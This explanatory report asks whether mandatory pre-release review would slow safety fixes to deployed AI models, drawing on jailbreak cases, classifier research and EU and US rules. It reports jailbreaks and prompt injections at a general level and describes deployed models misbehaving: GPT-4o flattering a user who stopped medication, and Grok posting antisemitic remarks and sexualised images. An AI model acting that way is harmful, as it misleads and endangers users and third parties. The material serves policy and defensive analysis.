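# Would mandatory pre-release review slow safety fixes to deployed AI models?

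## The question and the background needed to answer it

Mandatory pre-release review is any legal requirement that an AI developer notify a regulator, run tests or obtain approval before releasing a new or changed model. Several bills before the US Congress would create such a requirement, aimed mainly at new and more capable models. Developers also keep changing deployed models (those already used by people outside the company). Some of these changes are safety fixes, meant to stop a harmful behaviour or a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). If the requirement covers changed models, a safety fix may have to wait in the same queue as a new product, leaving people exposed to a known flaw for longer. But the review may also catch a fix that doesn't work or causes new harm.

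### What a deployed system consists of

A chatbot or coding assistant is built around a language model. The core of the model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts by training. Changing the weights requires further training, which can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The product also has parts outside the weights. One is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, which a developer can edit without any training. Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check requests or answers and block harmful ones. Access controls determine who may use the model and for what.

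Two models that the developer Anthropic released in June 2026 show how much depends on the safeguards around a model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. If a classifier on Fable 5 detects a possibly dangerous cybersecurity request, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead of letting Fable 5 answer. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and searches past usage for patterns of misuse. None of these layers is reliable alone, but an attacker has to get past all of them.

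A safety fix can be a reworded instruction, a retrained classifier, access for fewer customers or a retrained model. Anthropic responded to one reported jailbreak of Fable 5 with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one had. A rule about "models" may or may not cover a new classifier, depending on its wording.

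### Why fixes come after release

Testing before release does not remove the need for fixes. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Three days after the launch, the government acted on a report of a narrower jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expects somebody will eventually find universal ones.

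A developer has an interest in saying so, but outside testers report much the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks. In their experience, a company that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it. Google, however, has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If Google is right, a two-week review would add a little to an already long wait for a fix, but if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, the review could easily be the longest part of that wait.

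### Four kinds of pre-release review

People use "vetting" for rules that differ a great deal in what the developer must wait for.

The lightest duty is notice, which requires the developer to file or publish a document before release. The developer can release the model as soon as the document is filed or published, unless the law sets a waiting period. The nearest existing examples are state laws such as California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, these laws centre on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are written plans for managing severe risks.

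A rule can also require testing without giving the tester a veto, in which case the developer only has to wait for the test to finish. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue for voluntary testing with the existing tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the Commerce Department, and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. In Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly suggests that giving regulators early access as advisers could be preferable to giving them a veto.

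If a regulator has the power to block releases, a developer may go ahead with a release unless the regulator stops it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting such a power in September 2026, with a right for the company to challenge the decision in federal court. The developer must wait for as long as the regulator has to object before release, which can be zero if the regulator may only step in afterwards.

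Under an approval rule, release is unlawful until the regulator agrees to it. The MONITOR Act, one of three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would work this way. If an overworked regulator does nothing, a fix that needs approval stays in the queue, whereas under a power to block it can go out when the review period ends. Staffing is a worry in the United States. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory review but considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment and asks for at least $100 million a year.

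The text of a rule does not always show which kind it is. China's registration of generative AI services began as a light requirement, but regulators turned it into licensing by withholding approval until a model satisfied them, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that presents the case as a warning. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a formally voluntary review. Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for the new GPT-5.6. McNeal (2026) relays the remark in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. The libertarian Cato Institute called the result "a licensing system in disguise". An estimate of delay based only on a rule's text can therefore be badly wrong.

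### The objection and the reply

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak online that works on the first try. Attackers need no skill to use it and can start within hours, while a review takes days or weeks. During the review, attackers can keep using the jailbreak even though the developer has a working fix, because the developer can't legally release it. The faster a developer builds a fix, the larger the share of the delay that comes from review. If a fix takes a day to build and two weeks to clear, nearly all of the delay is spent waiting for the regulator. Some products also change too often for case-by-case review to be workable. The coding-assistant company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, according to Lawfare. A developer that faces a review for every change also has a reason to save up small fixes and file them together, which delays the ones that were ready first.

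Critics of review have mostly made this case about new releases, not fixes. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, contrasts development cycles of months with the five to nine years that US safety reviews of new aircraft take, and warns that a permission requirement would discourage iteration. That warning applies quite well to fixes, but the aircraft figure is weak evidence of how long a regulator would need to review a retrained classifier. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Politico that American technology governance has traditionally responded to harm after the fact. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said that government approval would create "a false sense of security", because a laboratory test can cover only some of the uses of a general-purpose technology. The American Enterprise Institute's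 *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* contains the same warning. If they are right about testing, more flaws will surface after release, and fixing them quickly will matter more. But the developer's own tests of a fix have the same weakness, which is an argument for having someone else review the fix too.

Supporters of review can reply that a change its developer calls an improvement may still be unsafe. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users to a dangerous degree. It told one person who reported stopping their medication, "I am so proud of you". OpenAI withdrew the update. The episode supports both sides, since a review might have caught the bad update, but a review of the withdrawal would have kept the bad update in use for longer. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an analysis by the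 non-profit The Future Society, discusses this case alongside a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers.

The Future Society also reviewed 143 changelogs, or public lists of changes, from five AI companies between October 2023 and January 2025. It judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk and that only 4.8% focused on safety and security. The first figure measures potential risk, not actual harm, and includes updates such as a new feature or an app for another kind of phone. The second probably understates how often developers make safety fixes, because companies have little reason to announce every adjustment to a classifier. Still, the figures make it hard to defend exempting all updates on the ground that most are repairs.

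The Future Society proposes a full risk assessment for updates that add capabilities or features, and a simplified assessment or none for minor ones. It also proposes that policy encourage safety enhancements. It concedes that the hard part is defining and measuring changes so that a significant jump in capability cannot avoid full assessment by being labeled harmless. Sexton wants any order to block or release a model to be time-bound and as reversible as possible. He concedes that agencies can take years to make decisions, while new models appear every few months.

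Hardly anyone on either side of this debate wants urgent fixes to wait. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations, including Encode AI and FAR.AI, asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment. Yet Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had told Politico in May that developers should continue to "iterate and modify and monitor" after release, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, wants developers to fix reported jailbreaks urgently. Anthropic objected to the recall of a widely used model over one narrow jailbreak, but said in the same statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The open question is whether a regulator can separate urgent fixes from other changes quickly and reliably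 enough.

### What happens to the service during a review

The harm from delaying a fix depends on what the service does in the meantime, so the number of days a review adds is a poor measure of harm on its own.

If the model keeps running without the fix, people remain fully exposed to the flaw. A jailbreak mostly endangers outsiders, such as the owners of computers that an attacker breaks into, while a harmful behaviour like GPT-4o's flattery endangers the users themselves. The danger added by each day of delay also depends on what the flaw lets people do. Anthropic tested the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found and reported that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. If that is right, another week without the fix would have added little danger. The same delay would add much more danger if a universal jailbreak gave step-by-step help with a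 biological weapon.

The developer can also keep the service running with an interim measure, a step that limits harm while engineers build the fix or officials review it. It might block a feature, send risky requests to a weaker model, or carry out a rollback, which is a return to an earlier version. A rollback can undo a bad update but does little against a jailbreak that also works on the earlier version. Broad blocks help with more kinds of problems, but they also catch harmless questions. At launch, Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms or laboratory results, to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic then spent several weeks refining the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. It chose the block to avoid delaying the launch, but a developer waiting for a reviewer could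 do the same, and the delay would then mostly make the model less useful. The rule would have to allow this, because a block is itself a change to the deployed system. A rule that requires prior review of every change to a safety classifier would delay the interim measure along with the fix.

Switching the service off ends the exposure, but legitimate users lose access, as they did from June 12 to July 1, 2026, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 to comply with a US export-control order. The developer also loses business, which gives it a strong reason to finish the fix and press the regulator for an answer. It has less reason to do so when the service keeps running unfixed and other people bear most of the risk.

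Anyone judging a particular rule first needs to know whether it covers the fix and how long the fix would take without review. They then need to estimate how much delay review would add and what the service would do during that delay, and compare the resulting harm with the harm from the faulty fixes that review would catch. If the delay looks worse, they need to consider whether a faster route for urgent fixes would solve the problem and whether the regulator could keep that route up to date.

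## How long a safety fix takes without review

Without outside review, developers have released safety fixes within a few hours to about two months. The time varies because deleting a line of instructions takes far less work than retraining a classifier, and because people count from different moments. A developer usually counts from the day it learned of a flaw. For the people at risk, the count starts when the flaw goes live or when the first attacker finds it, which can be much earlier. Review adds its delay near the end, once the developer has a fix to submit.

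### The steps of a fix

Before a developer can fix a flaw, somebody has to notice it. Users, outside researchers and government testers report flaws, and developers pay people to look for them. Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The company also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. With Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks that spread over many requests.

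Finding flaws is getting faster. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks to months.

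The developer then confirms the report and decides how urgent it is. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it. Anthropic plans to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it confirms their severity. The first judgement of a flaw can be wrong. In 2025 testers from CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought them useless to attackers. After further analysis, they built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

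Next the developer builds and tests the fix. In 2025 Anthropic published unusually precise times for a retrained classifier: 30 to 40 minutes to create it and one to two hours to evaluate it. Putting it into production could take days more. For planning, the company expected that adjustments to existing classifiers would often take one to ten days. It expected a fix to take weeks to months if an attack exposed a basic weakness that required a new kind of defence. So in the quicker cases the computing takes less than three hours, and the rest of the time presumably goes into investigating, deciding and deploying.

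Many developers release a change in stages. They may give it to a small share of users first, or run a new classifier silently on real traffic to count how often it would block something. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) used such a silent run to measure false alarms. After full release, staff watch for complaints and for new ways around the fix. A developer in a hurry can shorten the staged release, but then a faulty fix reaches everybody at once.

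### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Some users had the bad version for up to five days, including the roughly three days it took OpenAI to notice the problem. A one-week review of the rollback would have extended that to up to twelve days.

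OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. A reviewer who checked only the test results would probably have passed the update, while one who asked the expert testers what bothered them might have stopped it. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

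The rollback stopped the immediate harm but did not fix its cause. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it was still testing further fixes and planned to change its training methods and system prompts. Those changes were much less urgent because users already had the older version back. A regulator could have spent weeks reviewing them with little added risk to anyone, as long as the prompt edit and the rollback had gone ahead at once.

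### Grok in 2025 and 2026

xAI has had to repair Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, several times. In February 2025, users reading Grok's public system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer told them that the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). In May, Grok began making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in answers on unrelated subjects. It appeared to behave normally the next day, and xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code-review process.

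The failure of July 2025 was worse. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code around the model restored old instructions, and Grok then posted antisemitic remarks. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company then removed the old instructions and reworked the surrounding system. It blamed the system prompt, not the underlying language model, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Having the fault in the prompt made the repair much easier, since xAI only had to delete the faulty text.

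Researchers had found Grok producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. On January 9, 2026, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Five days later, on January 14, X announced that it was blocking all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also began to block some image generation by location, DW reported.

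The fix took longer than the five days between the two steps suggest. The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the new block was not yet working, and TechSpot (2026) cited reports that people could easily bypass it. The date of a company's announcement is therefore weak evidence of when a fix took effect. An outside tester might have found the gaps within a day, but holding back the block during that test would have left subscribers free to make the images.

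### How the kinds of fix compare

Repairs to ordinary product code can be as quick as prompt edits. OpenAI fixed the two ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. The security company Zenity found another flaw, AgentForger, in OpenAI's agent tools and disclosed it on June 4, 2026. OpenAI accepted the findings within a day and had a fix in place four days after the disclosure, on June 8, according to SecurityWeek.

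Changing the weights takes more work, because the developer also has to check behaviour unrelated to the flaw. In December 2025 OpenAI retrained the model behind the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The company shipped the new model to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI's account of the fix, does not give the time from discovery to release. If outsiders had not yet found these attacks, a somewhat later release would have done little harm.

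| Kind of fix | Speed without review | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Immediate, once the developer has identified the account | Can lock out an innocent user, and leaves the flaw open to everyone else |
| System prompt edit | Hours, as with GPT-4o | Can change answers in every conversation, as Grok's old instructions did |
| New or retrained classifier | Often one to ten days, but weeks if it must separate very similar requests | Can block harmless requests |
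| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Removes improvements and brings back the older version's flaws |
| Retraining the weights | Probably weeks, though developers publish few times | Can alter unrelated behaviour |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Takes the service away from every legitimate user |

The fastest measures are mostly crude, so developers often use them as stopgaps. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt before rolling back the model, and xAI restricted access to Grok's image tool before announcing a filter.

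Even a classifier takes time to make more precise. To reduce false alarms in Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful and ambiguous research questions. Anthropic released the update on August 7, 2026, 59 days after the model's launch.

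### Why open weights are different

These fixes depend on the developer's control over the running system. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run a copy on their own computers. The developer can't ban users of that copy, edit its system prompt or switch it off. It can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want the harmful behaviour have reason to keep the old one. They can also leave out any safety classifier that came with the model. Anthropic considered a similar danger in its plans against theft, where an attacker who steals the weights could run the model without its safeguards or make an unprotected version widely available.

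A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can patch that service, but copies run elsewhere get the fix only if the people running them install it. Delay from review therefore matters less for the copies most likely to cause harm, since those may never get the fix. Mistakes in the original release are more serious because the developer cannot take the weights back.

### Research on faster fixes

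Much early jailbreak research sought defences that would withstand every attack, but attackers broke even leading ones within hours of release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed instead that developers watch for new kinds of jailbreak and block each kind entirely after seeing a few examples. They tested this on six known jailbreak strategies and three language models, each with a separate guard model that screened incoming requests. For each strategy, they took a few successful attacks and had another language model write up to 1,000 variants, which they used to train or adjust the defences.

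The best of the five methods was retraining the guard model. With one example of each attack strategy, the retrained model cut the success rate of similar attacks by an average of 99.6%, and of unseen altered versions by 93.6%. Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. About 12% of attacks still succeeded without them, compared with roughly 1.3% with the full set. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

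These results show that a defence can learn from very few examples, but not that a company can respond within hours. Peng and colleagues assumed that somebody would spot the successful attacks afterwards. They also warned that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can cause great damage, since the damage may come before any fix. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs long, repeated use of the jailbroken model.

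Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier version of its classifiers. It trained on variants of the earlier half and tested on the later half, which is closer to real use because new attacks arrive after training. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic's times for building and evaluating a classifier come from this work.

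The classifiers have also become easier to update. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers trained them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, so a developer can respond to a new threat by revising the rules and generating new training data. The first system increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% with a two-stage design, in which a check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. Their final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single large classifier they had started from.

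In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on that system, no tester found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight dangerous test questions. Expert attackers had found universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Better classifiers can make emergencies rarer, but developers still need to be able to fix them quickly.

By 2026 at least one company had automated most of the repair. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a small safety classifier sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor, where some of the researchers work. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing examples. The system then takes about five hours to generate training data, three to check it and six to retrain the classifier. The whole process takes about 16 hours,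 though some updates need another eight hours of training. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours for each threat. The new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. The score penalises both missed threats and false alarms.

From April to June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other after two failed attempts. This is good evidence that a company can update a working product within a day, but the classifier is small and the system handles only single requests or exchanges, not long conversations. One of the new threats was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, so a company can use the same fast process to add political filtering as easily as to block a jailbreak.

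Other researchers want to remove the human step as well. The guardrail in *DARWIN* (2026) trains continuously against a program that keeps producing new attacks, and it caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks. That figure doesn't measure how much harmless material it blocked. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds what it finds to its reference material, with no human intervention. It uses popularity as a rough sign of a dataset's quality, which an attacker could try to exploit by promoting a misleading dataset. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation because it makes their system harder to poison in this way.

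### Which steps take longest

Building the fix for a familiar kind of flaw is no longer the slow part. In the GPT-4o case, noticing the problem took about three of the five days, and Anthropic can take longer to deploy a new classifier than to train it. Ming and colleagues write that the pace at Sangfor now depends on how quickly threats surface and updates "clear release review", not on engineering effort. Any outside review would come on top of that internal check, unless the regulator accepted the company's tests in place of its own.

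A fix still takes a long time to build when it needs a new type of defence, new weights or a classifier that can tell very similar requests apart. A two-week review would have lengthened the 59-day wait for Fable 5's improved biology classifier by about a quarter. Safety would not have suffered, because the broad block would have stayed in place during the review.

The same two weeks could give attackers far more opportunity when fixes are quick. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, partly because it could fix them quickly. Suppose one appeared every 20 days and took two days to fix. Attackers would have a working jailbreak 10% of the time. If every fix then waited two weeks for approval, and no interim measure blocked the attack, they would have one 80% of the time.

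## Which fixes a review rule would cover

A law can delay a safety fix only if the fix meets the law's review trigger, the test that decides which changes need review. In December 2026, few chatbot fixes met a trigger that would make the developer wait for an official. The European and state rules mostly require developers to assess changes themselves and publish or file documents, and the federal review is voluntary on paper. Congress could change that by passing the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. Whether a fix had to wait would then depend largely on whether the repaired model counted as a new one.

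### How to read a trigger

Some draft rules cover only changes to the model itself. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, for example, treats anyone who "substantially modifies the weights or other parameters" of an existing model as the developer of the resulting one. Under wording like that, a company could rewrite a system prompt or replace a safety classifier without triggering the rule. But the rule would also exclude some dangerous changes. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 came from restored instructions, with no change to the weights.

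A rule also needs a test for which changes require review. The simplest test covers any new version, which leaves little to argue about but puts a one-line prompt edit in the same review queue as a new model.

Most AI laws instead set the threshold at a "substantial" modification. The word excludes trivial edits but means little until somebody defines it. If the statute doesn't define it, the reader has to find out whether a regulator will or whether each developer writes its own definition.

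A rule can also depend on how much computing power a change uses. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^25, far more than a targeted safety retraining needs. A developer can check a compute threshold in minutes, but compute is a poor guide to danger, since a short training run can remove a model's refusals.

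A capability trigger covers changes that let the model do something new, such as finding software vulnerabilities that the old version missed. Most safety fixes reduce what users can do with the model, so they should fall outside it. But retraining can have side effects, so the developer has to test the model to find out whether the trigger applies, which takes time even if it doesn't.

A trigger based on risk comes closest to what legislators care about, but it also relies most on judgement. A rule that covers only increases in risk would exempt most fixes. A rule that covers any significant change in risk would include the most effective fixes, because they change the risk most. US medical device rules use the broader test, covering changes that could significantly affect safety. If developers judge the risk themselves, they can get it wrong. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o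 was an improvement, and would probably have decided that it didn't need review.

Rules with the same trigger wording can require different things when a change is covered, such as publishing a report on the day of release or waiting for a licence.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

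Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition therefore excludes planned changes, as well as unplanned changes that affect neither compliance nor purpose, which would include many prompt edits. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) also excludes changes that the provider "pre-determined" and documented at the first assessment. This works as a predetermined change plan, which is accepted in advance and lets the developer make the changes it describes without a new review.

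The provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, although some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside body to do it. Under Article 46, a provider can ask a national authority for permission to supply a system before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health.

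Under Article 20, however, a provider that finds its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the correction is an unplanned substantial modification, the provider can disable the system while it completes the new assessment.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The current consolidated text has the date that applies to a particular system.

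The rules for general-purpose models matter more for chatbots. They have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. They do not require developers to obtain approval. The Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same provider as further development of the same model, so a retrained version does not automatically need new paperwork.

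The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories with the most advanced models must write a model report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and update it if they have reason to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined", for instance because further training has changed the model's capabilities. If the cause is a change the developer made deliberately, the developer must finish the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. This requirement has no exception for urgent fixes.

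That could delay a fix, but few fixes should run into it. A classifier that blocks more attacks strengthens the justification. Discovering a serious jailbreak may well undermine the justification, but then the discovery, not the fix, triggers the updated report. The developer can release the fix first and finish the report within a reasonable time. The difficult case is a retrained model that closes the jailbreak and is also noticeably more capable.

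### California, New York and Illinois

California's S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a new frontier model (one of the largest models) or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Because the developer can publish the report and release the fix at the same time, the only delay is the time it takes to prepare the report.

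The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to report. In effect, each company sets its own threshold for reporting, and the state can object later. This fits the law's purpose as described in a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, which said the bill relied on disclosure and set no particular standards for a developer's safety plans.

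A company can make its own framework stricter than the statute, and large developers have to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company promises a full risk assessment before releasing any retrained model, it has to do one each time, and that could take much longer than the report. A developer that wants to release urgent fixes quickly should therefore allow for them in its framework.

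S.B. 53 has no emergency exception to the reporting duty. With same-day publication, most developers would hardly need one.

New York and Illinois have followed California. All three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while letting government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to S.B. 53, applies from January 1, 2027. Illinois S.B. 315 is similar, as are the Michigan and Massachusetts bills that CSIS lists alongside it. This shared design does not require developers to wait for an official's permission. A company working in all three states still has to compare the laws' definitions,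 because it will have to follow the strictest one.

### The voluntary federal review

The reviews of new frontier models in the 2026 executive order are voluntary, so no fix legally has to wait for one. House members published a rival legislative draft a few days after the order, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The White House finalised a framework for these tests in August. CBS News (2026) reported that it had still not released the framework as of September 10. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether the framework covered updates to released models, who decided, or what happened in an emergency.

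The review may be more binding in practice than it is in law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill for its next launch might check with officials before replacing a deployed model, even though no statute requires it.

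### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan, an original sponsor, announced a revised version on November 19. Targeted News Service reported that she released a summary first, with the full text to follow. The July wording still shows how hard a trigger is to write.

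Like California's law, the July bill requires a public report no later than the release of a model that is new or "includes a substantial modification". The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a similar requirement. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) compares that requirement with the state laws.

The July bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that also "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, releasing weights and letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such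 as help with a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Many of the fixes developers have had to make would fall outside this definition. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Grok's sexualised images came close to a catastrophic risk in this sense, so fixing them would not require such an assessment. A new classifier against biological-weapons questions is more relevant to catastrophic risk, but it reduces that risk and leaves the model deployed as before. Even if the classifier counted as a "new feature", the other half of the definition should exclude it. The classifier is not itself a frontier model either, since that term covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

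It is much less clear whether the bill would cover retraining the main model. Read literally, the definition leaves out new weights that users reach through the same app, because the company has not changed how it deploys the model. Yet the bill's definition of a frontier model counts compute from "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that fine-tuning is a substantial modification. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shortens this to "any subsequent substantial modification", which supports the same reading. The reporting duty also applies to any "new" model, but the bill does not define "new". A developer could argue that its repaired model is neither new nor substantially modified, though a regulator could plausibly disagree on both points.

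The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for which changes count as substantial modifications. Large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. Until the criteria exist, those developers would have only the definition to apply.

A fix that qualifies would require a report but not approval. The report must include any catastrophic-risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, along with their results. The reporting duty has no emergency exception, but two other provisions ease it slightly. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can have a fix tested externally before publishing anything. If a release is confidential for security reasons, the developer can send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.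 The delay might help a repaired model reach a few trusted customers, but it would not help users of a public chatbot.

The largest developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses how well they control catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that a material change to a model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification. None of these checks would have to finish before a release.

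A fix could be delayed if the government has already ordered the model suspended or restricted. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce issue such an order for a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to any model made by modifying the original's weights. A developer that retrained the model to remove the danger therefore could not release the new version until the Secretary rescinded the order or a court intervened. The rule is sensible because a developer could otherwise escape an order with a token round of training. If the order had suspended the service, the delay would also do less harm than most.

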